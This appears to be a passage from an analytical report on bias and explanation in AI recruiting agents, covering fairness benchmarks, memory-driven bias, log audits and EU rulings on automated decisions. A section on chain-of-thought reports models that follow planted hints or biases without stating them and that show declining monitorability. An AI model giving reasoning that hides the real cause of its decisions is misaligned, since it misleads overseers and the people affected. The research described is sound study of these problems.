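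The size of this effect follows from a short argument. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at or below x, and draw k independent scores. A value x lies between the lowest and the highest of them unless all k scores are at or below x, which has probability F(x)^k, or all k are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up the remaining probability over all values of x gives the expected spread:

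E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx.

For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.128σ for two draws and 2.534σ for six. The ratio is 2.25, so almost all of the 2.4 was an artefact of the different numbers of draws.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model accepts a weak candidate 10% of the time regardless of the name, the probability that two calls give different answers is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. For six calls, the probability that the answers don't all match is 1 − 0.9^6 − 0.1^6 = 47%, or 2.6 times as high.

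The remedy is to compare the spread across six names with the spread that six draws of noise would produce, which the team estimated from its repeated calls. Of 40 combinations, some of them superseded, 32 exceeded the noise level under the faulty comparison and 10 did under the corrected one. Any firm that compares its agent's treatment of several groups with the difference between two repeat runs will make the same mistake.

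The size of the spread doesn't show whether the same group keeps losing, and even a narrow spread can hide a small but consistent disadvantage. The team therefore added a second test, which shuffles the six name labels within each profile 10,000 times. If names don't matter, the gap between group averages under the real labels should be similar to the gaps under shuffled labels.

### What the models did

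In most combinations, the spread was no larger than noise. The noise was stable enough to give a meaningful ratio of spread to noise in 23 of the 34 combinations, and their median ratio was 0.88. Two combinations, both with Llama, had ratios clearly above 1, but the shuffling test showed no consistent order among the groups in either.

After a correction for the number of tests, the shuffling test found an effect in four combinations, all in hiring and spread across three models. White male names scored lowest in all four, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest-scoring group on the 100-point scale. The standard deviation of the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise, so a candidate's score usually changed more when the team repeated the call than when it changed the name.

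The direction fits Gao and colleagues' finding that most recent models slightly favour Black-sounding names, but it is uncertain. The shuffling test shows that the labels matter, but it doesn't show which group scores lowest. When Haiku reasoned step by step, Black male names scored lowest, by 4.54 points. This was the largest gap in the study, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

Small shifts in score can still change decisions. With the direct prompt, Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. The ratio of 0.77 made this the only one of the 34 combinations to fail the four-fifths rule. The benchmark deliberately includes many borderline candidates, so the ratio is weak evidence of how the model would treat a real pool of applicants.

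The results provide only weak evidence about the two predictions of the team's Bias Conduction Framework. The benchmark couldn't fully test for masking (equal wording that hides unequal actions) because it stored decisions and scores but no text. It could check whether scores and decisions diverged, and Sonnet's pointed in the same direction.

The results also showed no clear sign of amplification, since the ratios did not rise steadily from the direct prompt to the more elaborate ones. One ratio did jump, from 0.88 to 2.40, when Llama could ask for more information about loan applicants. The team considers amplification unproven rather than refuted. I think the experiment hardly tested it, because a model that imagines a debate within one call is hardly a more complex system than one that doesn't.

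The benchmark comes closest to measuring a procedure by giving models the option to ask for more information. In hiring, Haiku asked for more about 16.7% of Black women and 8.3% of white women, but this difference was compatible with chance under the shuffling test. Models that asked received no information, because the benchmark never ran any tools.

The mostly negative results rule out large effects better than moderate ones. In hiring, the design had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations for one group, but only a 66% chance of detecting one of 0.5. Three of the four models also come from one company. Names also signal more than race. People may associate a name with a social class, and two models that rated the names often rated the Hispanic ones as foreign.

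### Bare profiles and realistic ones

Simple tests can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found that instructions against bias reduced disparities in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the prompt contained realistic detail.

A recruiting agent's prompt is full of such detail. By the time the agent decides whom to remind, it has read the firm's instructions, 200 profiles and several replies. If the firm adds "do not discriminate" to the prompt and tests the agent on bare profiles, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in a real run. The absence of bias in AgentFairBench is similarly weak evidence, because its profiles are short and neutral by design.

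### Several models deciding together

Dwork and Ilvento proved that a system built from fair components can be unfair. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues looked for a similar effect in groups of language models. Three different models in each group discussed a case until they agreed or reached five rounds. In one format, each model saw what the others had said and refined the answer. In the other, each first wrote a draft alone. Twelve groups predicted whether people in a US dataset earned more than $50,000, and eight judged credit risk from a German bank's records.

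The table shows three of the groups that predicted income. The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

| Models in the group | Gap for each model alone | Gap after discussion, in the two formats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
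| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The first group had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. Across all groups, discussion usually reduced bias slightly. Compared with a single model, the median change in the accuracy gap was a 3% drop for income and an 8% drop for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Madigan and colleagues conclude that testing the members separately can't show whether a group is fair.

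I think this advice is sound, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The income test used only 488 people. If a third of them were women, a different answer for three women would move the gap by almost two points, roughly the increase in the first row. The most dramatic figure, a tenfold increase in bias, is a ratio, and ratios become large when the starting gap is close to zero. The models in these groups also had no tools and only classified, so their discussion still just computes y = f(x), as a single classifier does.

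Other studies of bias in groups of models are hard to compare with this one. In *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026) reviewed 18 studies selected from an initial 350 and found that the studies used inconsistent measures, few of them designed for multi-agent systems. Seven of the 18 examined gender and six examined race.

### When tools run and memory lasts

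A few studies come closer to testing a working agent. In one, by Xu and colleagues, a chest X-ray agent chose and ran its own tools. It was more likely to make repeated calls to the tool that locates a finding in the image when the patient was male or older. The segmentation tool had the largest accuracy gaps on one dataset and the visualiser had the largest on the other, so a firm can't assume that a tool that caused no problem in one setting will cause none in another.

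Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built an agent much like the accounting firm's. It stores a recruiter's past shortlists, uses them to write a search, retrieves 20 candidates from a pool of real biographies and re-ranks them. The team simulated 1,000 recruiters with 10,000 job postings. The recruiters' past choices reflected both the share of men and women in each profession and how well each biography fitted the job.

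The study measured how much attention each gender would get from someone reading down the list. The person at rank r gets attention in proportion to 1/log₂(r + 1), so the first person gets 14% of the total and the twentieth gets 3%. The table gives men's share of attention before and after the agent re-ranked its results.

| How the agent used its memory | Recruiter who had mostly chosen men | Recruiter who had mostly chosen women |
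| --- | --- | --- |
| Only for re-ranking a list of ten men and ten women | 53% → 58% | 52% → 40% |
| For searching and re-ranking, including gender | 61% → 69% | 26% → 21% |
| For searching and re-ranking, with explicit mentions of gender removed | 55% → 56% | 39% → 40% |

The first row is the best evidence because its lists started balanced. The starting points in the other rows partly reflect the professions, since recruiters who had mostly chosen women were often hiring in fields with many women. Removing explicit mentions of gender almost eliminated the imbalance that re-ranking added, although words such as "actress" or "husband" remained.

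In 60.5% of cases, the agent also mentioned a gender preference in the instruction it wrote before searching. If the accounting firm's last few hires happened to be men, its agent might likewise add a preference for men to its search. AgentFairBench would not detect this, nor would any test that only swaps candidates' names. However, Gharat and colleagues fixed the order of steps in each experiment, so their agent ran tools but didn't decide which to run.

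Bias can also build up over time. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six models with three kinds of memory through 100 exchanges with a simulated user. Some of the user's questions contained a prejudiced remark, such as blaming a setback on a particular group. Every 20 exchanges, they tested the models on decisions such as estimating the salaries of people with identical qualifications.

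Bias grew over the 100 exchanges and spread to areas unrelated to the remarks. A standing instruction to be fair reduced the bias only slightly and briefly. Attaching a fairness label to each exchange before storing it cut the build-up by more than half. Because the experimenters supplied the prejudice, the study shows that memory can carry it into later decisions but doesn't measure how often real users would introduce it.

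### Auditing a log of actions

A firm that already uses an agent can examine the agent's past actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with a synthetic log in which a loan-servicing agent guessed borrowers' sex.

1. The auditor compares how often the agent proposed measures against borrowers. It did so for 36.9% of the accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's.
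2. This gap could simply reflect differences in risk, so the auditor sorts the accounts into ten bands by the risk score the agent was given and compares the two groups within each band. The gap remained, at about 6 points.
3. The auditor estimates the effect of the guess with a statistical model that holds risk constant. It gave a coefficient of 0.36, close to the 0.35 that the book's authors had built into the log.

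The comparison in the second step requires a good measure of what should justify the action. In the loan example, this is a risk score from outside the agent, but the recruiting agent ranks the candidates itself. Suppose it ranks women too low and then sends reminders strictly by rank. An auditor who compares men and women of equal rank will find nothing wrong with the reminders, although the agent has treated the women unfairly.

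A gap also doesn't show whether the agent used its guess directly or relied on something correlated with it, and the log contains only what the agent's designers chose to record.

Detecting unequal treatment also requires many cases. Suppose the agent reminds 50% of men who haven't replied and 40% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor needs about 385 people in each group. If each run includes 25 people who haven't replied, split evenly between men and women, the auditor needs about 31 runs that are similar enough to pool. A large recruitment agency could do that many in a week, but a small firm that hires two accountants a year could not collect enough.

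### Evidence from deployed hiring tools

The best evidence about hiring software in actual use concerns a model that scores applicants, not an agent. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that measures applicants' traits, such as risk-taking, through online games. A model then turns each applicant's results into a score and a recommendation. The data covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

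Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Individually, however, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of applications from Black people. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have advanced if the tool had recommended them at the same rate as the most favoured group.

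Pooling results across jobs hides unequal treatment within a job because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If an employer selects 60% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for one job, and 30% and 50% for another, the pooled rates are 45% and 50%, provided each group splits its applications evenly between the jobs. The ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.90 overall but 0.60 for the second job. The same problem arises with an agent that recruits for many kinds of job, and its provider would have a reason to publish the more favorable pooled figure.

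The data also shows that some people are rejected everywhere they apply, which an audit of a single employer would miss. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. If rejections were independent and all happened at the average rate of 41.8%, about one person in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) suggests that language models could cause a similar problem because they share biases. In its multiple-choice hiring tests, the models systematically excluded between 12.2% and 21.7% of people, depending on the demographic group. Many firms' recruiting agents may run on the same few models, and no firm could see this pattern in its own log.

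Bommasani and colleagues could also run the pymetrics models on people who had never applied for a given position, since the models always give the same score to the same input. They found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. Nobody can run this test on an agent whose decisions depend on how candidates respond to its messages.

Comparable evidence on deployed agents is hard to find. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reserve the term "recruiting agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, uses tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. By this definition, neither pymetrics nor the recommender at the job site Jobindex is an agent. The Jobindex recommender suggested candidates to recruiters for 41,390 jobs over 17 months, but the study of it measured how much recruiters used it, not whether it was fair.

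Zhao and Wei also point out that an agent searching the open web has no complete list of candidates. Without one, nobody can calculate what share of the qualified people the agent found or a selection rate that includes those it missed.

### What nobody has measured yet

The table compares the main studies by how much of an agent they tested.

| Study | Tools ran | Memory lasted between tasks | System chose its own next step | Outcome for real people |
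| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morla and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Madigan and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gharat and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bommasani and colleagues (a scorer) | No | No | No | Yes |

Studies can now measure whether a name changes a single decision, whether an agent uses its tools differently for different groups and whether memory shifts a ranking. An organisation with enough data can also compare the actions in its agent's log across groups. But none of these studies changed only a name and then followed an agent with working tools and lasting memory through a whole task it planned itself. They also didn't measure reminders, tone or negotiated offers, where a recruiting agent has the most freedom.

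Research on personal assistants has a similar gap. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that giving an agent a demographic persona unrelated to its task could reduce its performance by up to 26.2%. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) had models play members of different groups and choose between two options in hypothetical scenarios. A real assistant is more likely to infer who its user is gradually, and the *Atlas* does not settle whether small disparities then add up across tasks.

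A fuller test would probably be affordable. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three repeats, or 648 runs for six names. If each run took 50 calls to a model, that would be 32,400 calls. At the price they report for Haiku, $2.20 for 1,080 calls, the test would cost $66, or less than $700 even if the prompts were ten times as expensive. Providing realistic candidates who answer the agent's messages is harder, because real people would have to give up their time for a job that might not exist.

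## Does a record of an agent's steps explain its decision?

Tests over many runs can show that an agent treats groups differently, but a candidate who is rejected wants to know why. Researchers usually explain a predictive model's decision with a feature attribution, while many would start explaining an agent's decision from its trace, the record of its steps. Even a complete trace can leave out the cause of the decision, and a correct account of the cause may still not tell the candidate whether the firm had a good reason to reject her.

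### Job adverts and airline bookings

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attributions with traces in a series of experiments. They first trained two classifiers to sort online job adverts into IT jobs and others. The attributions made sense. For example, the word "software" pushed an advert towards IT and "accounting" pushed it away. To test whether the attributions were stable, they compared the order of the most important features when the input changed slightly. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

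ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and d is the number of places a feature moved. If the order stays the same, ρ is 1. With five features, it is 0.9 if two neighbours swap places, and 0.6 if the top feature drops to third and the bottom two swap. The result was 0.86 for a logistic regression, which is a simple model, and 0.61 for a small neural network.

The paper's abstract reports only the 0.86 figure. A stable method can still be unfaithful, since one that always picked the same irrelevant word would get a perfect stability score of 1.

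They then studied two agents. One, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, handled 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. The other, built on GPT-4.1, attempted 33 tasks that required finding information on the web. A third model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem. The table shows the results for the airline tasks.

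| Problem | Share of failed runs with a flag | Share of successful runs with a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost track of the state | 53% | 19% |
| Actions did not fit the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Did not follow a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
| Did not notice or recover from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

An agent loses track of the state when its picture of the situation no longer matches reality, for example when it relies on booking details that have since changed. This error was the clearest sign of failure. The agent succeeded in 38% of the runs flagged for it and 74% of the other runs.

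The evidence is weak, though. These percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but another table in the paper reports 28 and 22. If the implied counts are right, GPT-5 flagged lost state in 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for that difference. With six kinds of problem to test, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that at least one would have a p-value that low by luck.

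The web tasks provide even less evidence, because the agent succeeded at only two of them. GPT-5 flagged a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, which Chaduvula and colleagues take as a sign that such mistakes are decisive. But even if the flags were unrelated to success, there would be a more than one in four chance that neither success was flagged. In both successful runs, GPT-5 also judged that the agent's actions did not fit the user's goal.

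### What SHAP explained

Chaduvula and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by reducing each airline run to six yes-or-no labels, one for each kind of problem. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from these labels and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked fit with the user's goal as the most important label, followed by tracking the state and using tools correctly. They conclude that attribution can rank problems across many runs but can't show where a particular run went wrong.

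This is probably true, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise. The six labels contain no information about individual steps, so SHAP could not identify one. SHAP was also applied to a surrogate, the small model that predicted success from GPT-5's labels, rather than to the agent itself. A fairer test would take the step where a run went wrong and measure how much each part of the agent's state, such as an old search result or a note in memory, influenced its next action. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attributions for single steps can be informative in the right context.

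GPT-5's labels also need checking. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's judgements are subjective, and they leave human checks to later work, so it is unclear how often GPT-5 found the real fault.

Finding a fault is also different from justifying a decision. If an airline's agent leaves a passenger with the wrong ticket, an engineer wants to know which step caused the error. A recruiting agent can complete its task with no detectable fault, but the people it turned down still want to know whether the firm had a good reason.

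### Why written reasoning can leave out the cause

The text a model writes before it acts, called its chain of thought, is the obvious place to look for that reason, but it may omit part of it. A model generates this text in the same way as any other output. Developers train models mainly to get good results, and nothing in that process makes a model list everything that influenced its choice.

Emmons and colleagues distinguish two roles that written reasoning can play, and Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) test this distinction in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve at once, the model has to work through it in writing, so the text contains the steps it needs. If the model can settle on an answer immediately, the text may only rationalise that answer.

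Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint in an exam question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. When Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the rate at which models mentioned the hints they had used was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this figure as part of extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

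Dhoot and colleagues tried a similar method on eleven models, using science questions that each model could normally answer. They placed a simple hint to a wrong answer in the text around each question. They counted how often a model gave that answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it gave the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points, for two openly available models, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. When decoding the hint required a calculation, the difference fell close to zero for most models. The experiment can't show whether those models couldn't decode the hints or could but didn't follow them.

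This helps anyone who wants to catch an agent planning something complicated, but it helps a job applicant less. A name on a profile is like a simple hint. A model can notice it without calculating anything, so it may use the name without writing that down. It might still mention the name, because Dhoot and colleagues found that models often explained how they had used a hint even when they could have decoded it without writing anything.

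Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for the same problem in hiring. They gave seven models 1,336 pairs of a resume and a job description and asked whether to interview the candidate. Software generated factors that might influence the decision, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and produced two versions of each resume that differed in that factor. A factor counted as an "unverbalized bias" if it significantly changed the decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. By this measure, five of the seven models were biased towards women, and five towards candidates whose resumes suggested they were Black. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

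One of their loan cases shows that reasoning can mislead even when every fact in it is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 saw two applications with identical finances, one of which included a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

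That percentage may overstate the problem. Each model answered each version only once, so some flips were probably random, and reasoning that omits religion can still be faithful if religion didn't affect the decision. The models cited many factors in their reasoning, so those didn't count as unverbalized. The shift in the totals is harder to attribute to chance, and an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed it.

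Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators, including a score for faithfulness, but found that none of the three leading developers reports all five. A firm that relies on its agent's reasoning to explain decisions could therefore lose part of its explanation when it upgrades the model.

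### What a trace records and what it only asserts

Tool calls and their results are much better evidence than the model's explanation of its decision. A log written by the software around the model shows what the agent requested, what it received and what it did next, regardless of what the model wrote about its reasons.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to study 36 agents. In one task, a user wants the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The agent's search displays one reservation but reports that two match. A careful agent would open the other reservation or ask the user which one to cancel. In tasks of this kind, the agents acted on the record they could see in 54% of runs. Many even mentioned the second match in their reasoning. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the other record and then never acted without asking.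 The researchers only had to check the logs to see whether the second record appeared in a tool result before the agent acted.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) applies the same idea in software that replays an agent's run. The software checks whether the agent used the right tools on the right targets, and whether its later actions relied on results it had actually received. It doesn't read hidden reasoning or use another language model as an evaluator.

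A similar check could show whether the recruiting agent opened a candidate's reply before rejecting her. The table below lists what different entries in the agent's trace establish and what they do not.

| Entry in the trace | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A search query and its 200 results | What the agent asked for and which profiles it received | Why it chose those search terms |
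| A ranking with one candidate in 38th place | The order the agent produced | Which features of her profile put her there |
| A message, with the time of sending | What the agent wrote to her | Whether it would have written the same to someone else |
| "Not enough relevant experience" | That the model wrote this sentence | Whether her experience affected the decision |

Even when its entries are reliable, a log may be incomplete, and a summary of tool calls that the agent writes itself is only another of its claims. To find out whether a stated reason was the real one, someone has to change the relevant fact and rerun the step, which is difficult.

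### What the law requires

The most important ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The credit agency told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Its information also suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

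An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that the agency should disclose its formula and the woman's value for each factor, along with a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to a concise explanation, in plain language, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system is. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the national court still had to decide the dispute.

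The Court based all this on the purpose of the explanation, which is to let people use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The case concerned a credit score, but its reasoning has two fairly clear consequences for agents. A trace is a detailed description of every step, so a firm can't meet its duty just by handing it over. The agent's written reasoning isn't enough either, because the explanation must describe what the system actually applied. If the model wrote that a candidate lacked experience but rejected her for another reason, a firm that repeats what the model wrote gives her a false explanation, even if the firm believes it.

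Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right depends on how seriously the decision affects them, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. When the system is an agent, describing its role could matter a great deal. A job candidate would learn, for instance, whether the agent rejected her itself or only gave a recruiter a shortlist.

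### Causes and justifications

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the law should demand more than a technical explanation. A judge justifies a decision by setting out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that leads from them to the decision, and isn't expected to describe what happened in their brain along the way. Górski thinks a bank that refuses a loan should justify its decision in the same way. If the bank only tells an applicant that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards the rejection, the applicant still doesn't know whether the bank was entitled to consider age or what they can do about the rejection. The bank also can't justify a refusal just by citing an outside credit score, as a judge can't justify a ruling just by citing an expert's opinion.

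There is some evidence that attributions don't work well as legal explanations. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts assessed several explanations of an automated credit decision, including some from SHAP, and found them hard to understand and short of information. This included explanations that compared the applicant with similar people who had received a different result, so a counterfactual isn't automatically clear. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts judged whether an explanation complied with the GDPR largely by whether it helped people exercise their rights.

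Asking for justifications is risky because language models are very good at writing them. In the loan case above, Claude Sonnet 4 gave respectable reasons for rejecting one applicant and approving another with the same finances. Either decision would look justified on its own. Human judges can rationalise too, but they have to apply the same rules in the next case, and a higher court can check whether they did. An agent's justification needs a similar check that the stated reason was true, that it affected the decision and that the agent applied it to everyone else.

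Górski reads the right to an explanation as covering both causes and justifications, and suggests that language models could draft the justifications within logical rules written by experts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who needs which kind of explanation. An auditor needs evidence about causes, while the person affected needs reasons she can dispute.

### One rejection explained in three ways

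Suppose the accounting firm's agent rejects a candidate called Elena. Her online profile lists an accounting certificate as "in progress", but when the agent writes to her, she replies that she received it in June. The agent then ranks the 15 people who replied using its earlier notes on their profiles, so it treats her certificate as unfinished. It ranks her 11th and offers interviews only to the top eight. In its written reasoning, it attributes the rejection to other candidates' greater experience.

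The firm could explain this to Elena in three ways.

| Type of explanation | What Elena receives |
| --- | --- |
| Attribution | Your score was 0.48, compared with an average of 0.60. Certificate: −0.18. Years of experience: +0.08. Distance from the office: −0.02. |
| Trace | Step 4: read profile, noted certificate as in progress. Step 88: received reply. Step 93: ranked 15 people from notes, Elena 11th; reasoning: "others have more relevant experience". Step 94: offered eight interviews. Step 97: sent rejection. (The other 92 steps follow.) |
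| Reasons with a counterfactual | We gave priority to people who already have the certificate, because the job involves signing off accounts from the first week. Our notes list yours as in progress. If they had listed it as complete, we would have offered you an interview. You can ask a member of staff to review this decision. |

Elena can see from the attribution that her certificate counted against her, but not why. She may think the firm wanted a different qualification. The attribution also explains only the ranking, and the mistake happened earlier, when the agent failed to update its notes.

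The trace contains the mistake, and an auditor would probably find it. To find it herself, Elena would have to notice that the agent used its notes from step 4 and ignored her reply from step 88. The agent's stated reason is the easiest part to understand, but it would lead her to argue about her experience, which helped her according to the attribution.

The reasons with a counterfactual give her the best chance to contest the decision. She can correct the fact by sending her certificate. If she knows that new staff don't sign off accounts, she can dispute the rule. She can also ask whether everyone who got an interview had the certificate.

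All of this depends on the explanation being true, and the firm needs the other two methods to check that. It can use the attribution to choose which fact to test, and the trace to find where that fact entered the run. It can then repeat the ranking, say 20 times with the original note and 20 times with the note changed to "complete". If Elena gets an interview in 19 of the 20 repeats with the changed note and only 1 of the 20 with the original, the firm has good grounds for what it tells her.

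A true counterfactual can still leave out something important, because several different changes may each reverse the same decision. Suppose that Elena would also have got an interview in 15 of 20 repeats if her name had been Emily. The sentence about the certificate would still be true, but the firm would have left out the fact that mattered most. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't settle which counterfactual a firm must choose, and a firm has an incentive to pick the least embarrassing one. Elena can't run the test with another name herself, so an auditor or regulator would have to.

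Sometimes the cause has nothing to do with the candidate's qualifications. If the agent had rejected Elena because the firm's calendar was full, the honest explanation would be that she would have got an interview if she had replied sooner. This gives her nothing to correct, but she could still object to the firm choosing accountants by how often they check their messages.

### Length, trade secrets and other people's data

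An agent's trace can be very long. If each of the 200 profiles has 500 words, the profiles alone come to 100,000 words. An explanation short enough for a candidate to read must leave out almost all of the trace, and whoever writes it may leave out something that mattered to the decision. The firm can make the explanation easier to check by linking each sentence to the steps that support it. In Elena's case, a reviewer would need to check only four or five of the 97 steps.

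The trace also contains a lot of other people's data. A predictive model can score Elena without considering anyone else, but an explanation of why she came 11th out of 15 has to involve the people ranked above her. The firm could tell her, without naming anyone, that all eight people it invited had the certificate, but she couldn't check this and might reasonably be unwilling to take the firm's word for it.

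The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in the Austrian case. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. In Elena's case, the authority or court could read the eight profiles and check whether the firm applied its rule to everyone. This review is slow and requires someone with the time and skill to read a trace, so it will probably work better for serious disputes than for routine rejections.

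The same procedure applies to trade secrets, which for an agent might include the firm's instructions or a vendor's ranking method. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when that access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule, because an authority or court has to weigh each case. A contract that declared the whole trace confidential would therefore probably not free the firm from its duty to explain.

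A firm may not have the complete trace. Davies and Bearman point out that developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning, for example because competitors could use it to train their own models. The firm can still explain Elena's rejection if its contract with the vendor gives it access to the agent's notes, her reply and the ranking, which are enough to find the mistake.

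## Which of an agent's steps counts as the decision in law?

Elena can demand reasons under the GDPR only if her rejection counts as an automated decision. Many other duties begin only when a system does something the law names. New York City's hiring law covers systems that produce a "simplified output" such as a score, and the EU's AI Act imposes duties for systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk.

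A model that screens applications usually meets all of these conditions at once, because it produces a score for a listed purpose and the firm rejects people based on that score. An agent spreads the work over many steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, but an agent can do all four in a single step, or reach a result without any step that looks like a decision.

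Four people fail to get an interview with the accounting firm:

- Asha's profile never appears in the agent's search results.
- Ben appears among the 200 profiles but ranks 112th, so the agent doesn't write to him.
- Chloe gets a message and doesn't answer. The agent reminds some of the others but not her.
- Elena replies, ranks 11th of 15, and sees the interviews go to other people.

### When a score is already a decision

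Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In practice, this bans such decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

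The leading case is *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but not the weights it used. It argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain it to the woman without knowing how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA, which did know,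 would not have to explain anything to her.

Under the ruling, an earlier step can count as the decision. If a recruiter at the accounting firm interviews whoever the agent puts in its top eight, the ranking is probably the decision, even though a person sends the invitations. The trace can also help show how strongly later steps drew on the ranking. In the example, the agent wrote to all of its top 40 and to none of the other 160, so Ben's rank determined whether it wrote to him.

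It is less clear whether the ruling helps Asha. The job site chose the order of its search results, and the agent read only the first 200. If Asha was 230th, the site arguably made the decision, since the agent drew strongly on its ordering. The site's operator would answer that the site sorts profiles by relevance to a query and that the operator doesn't know what users will do with the list. *SCHUFA* doesn't settle this, because it concerned a score about one person's ability to pay.

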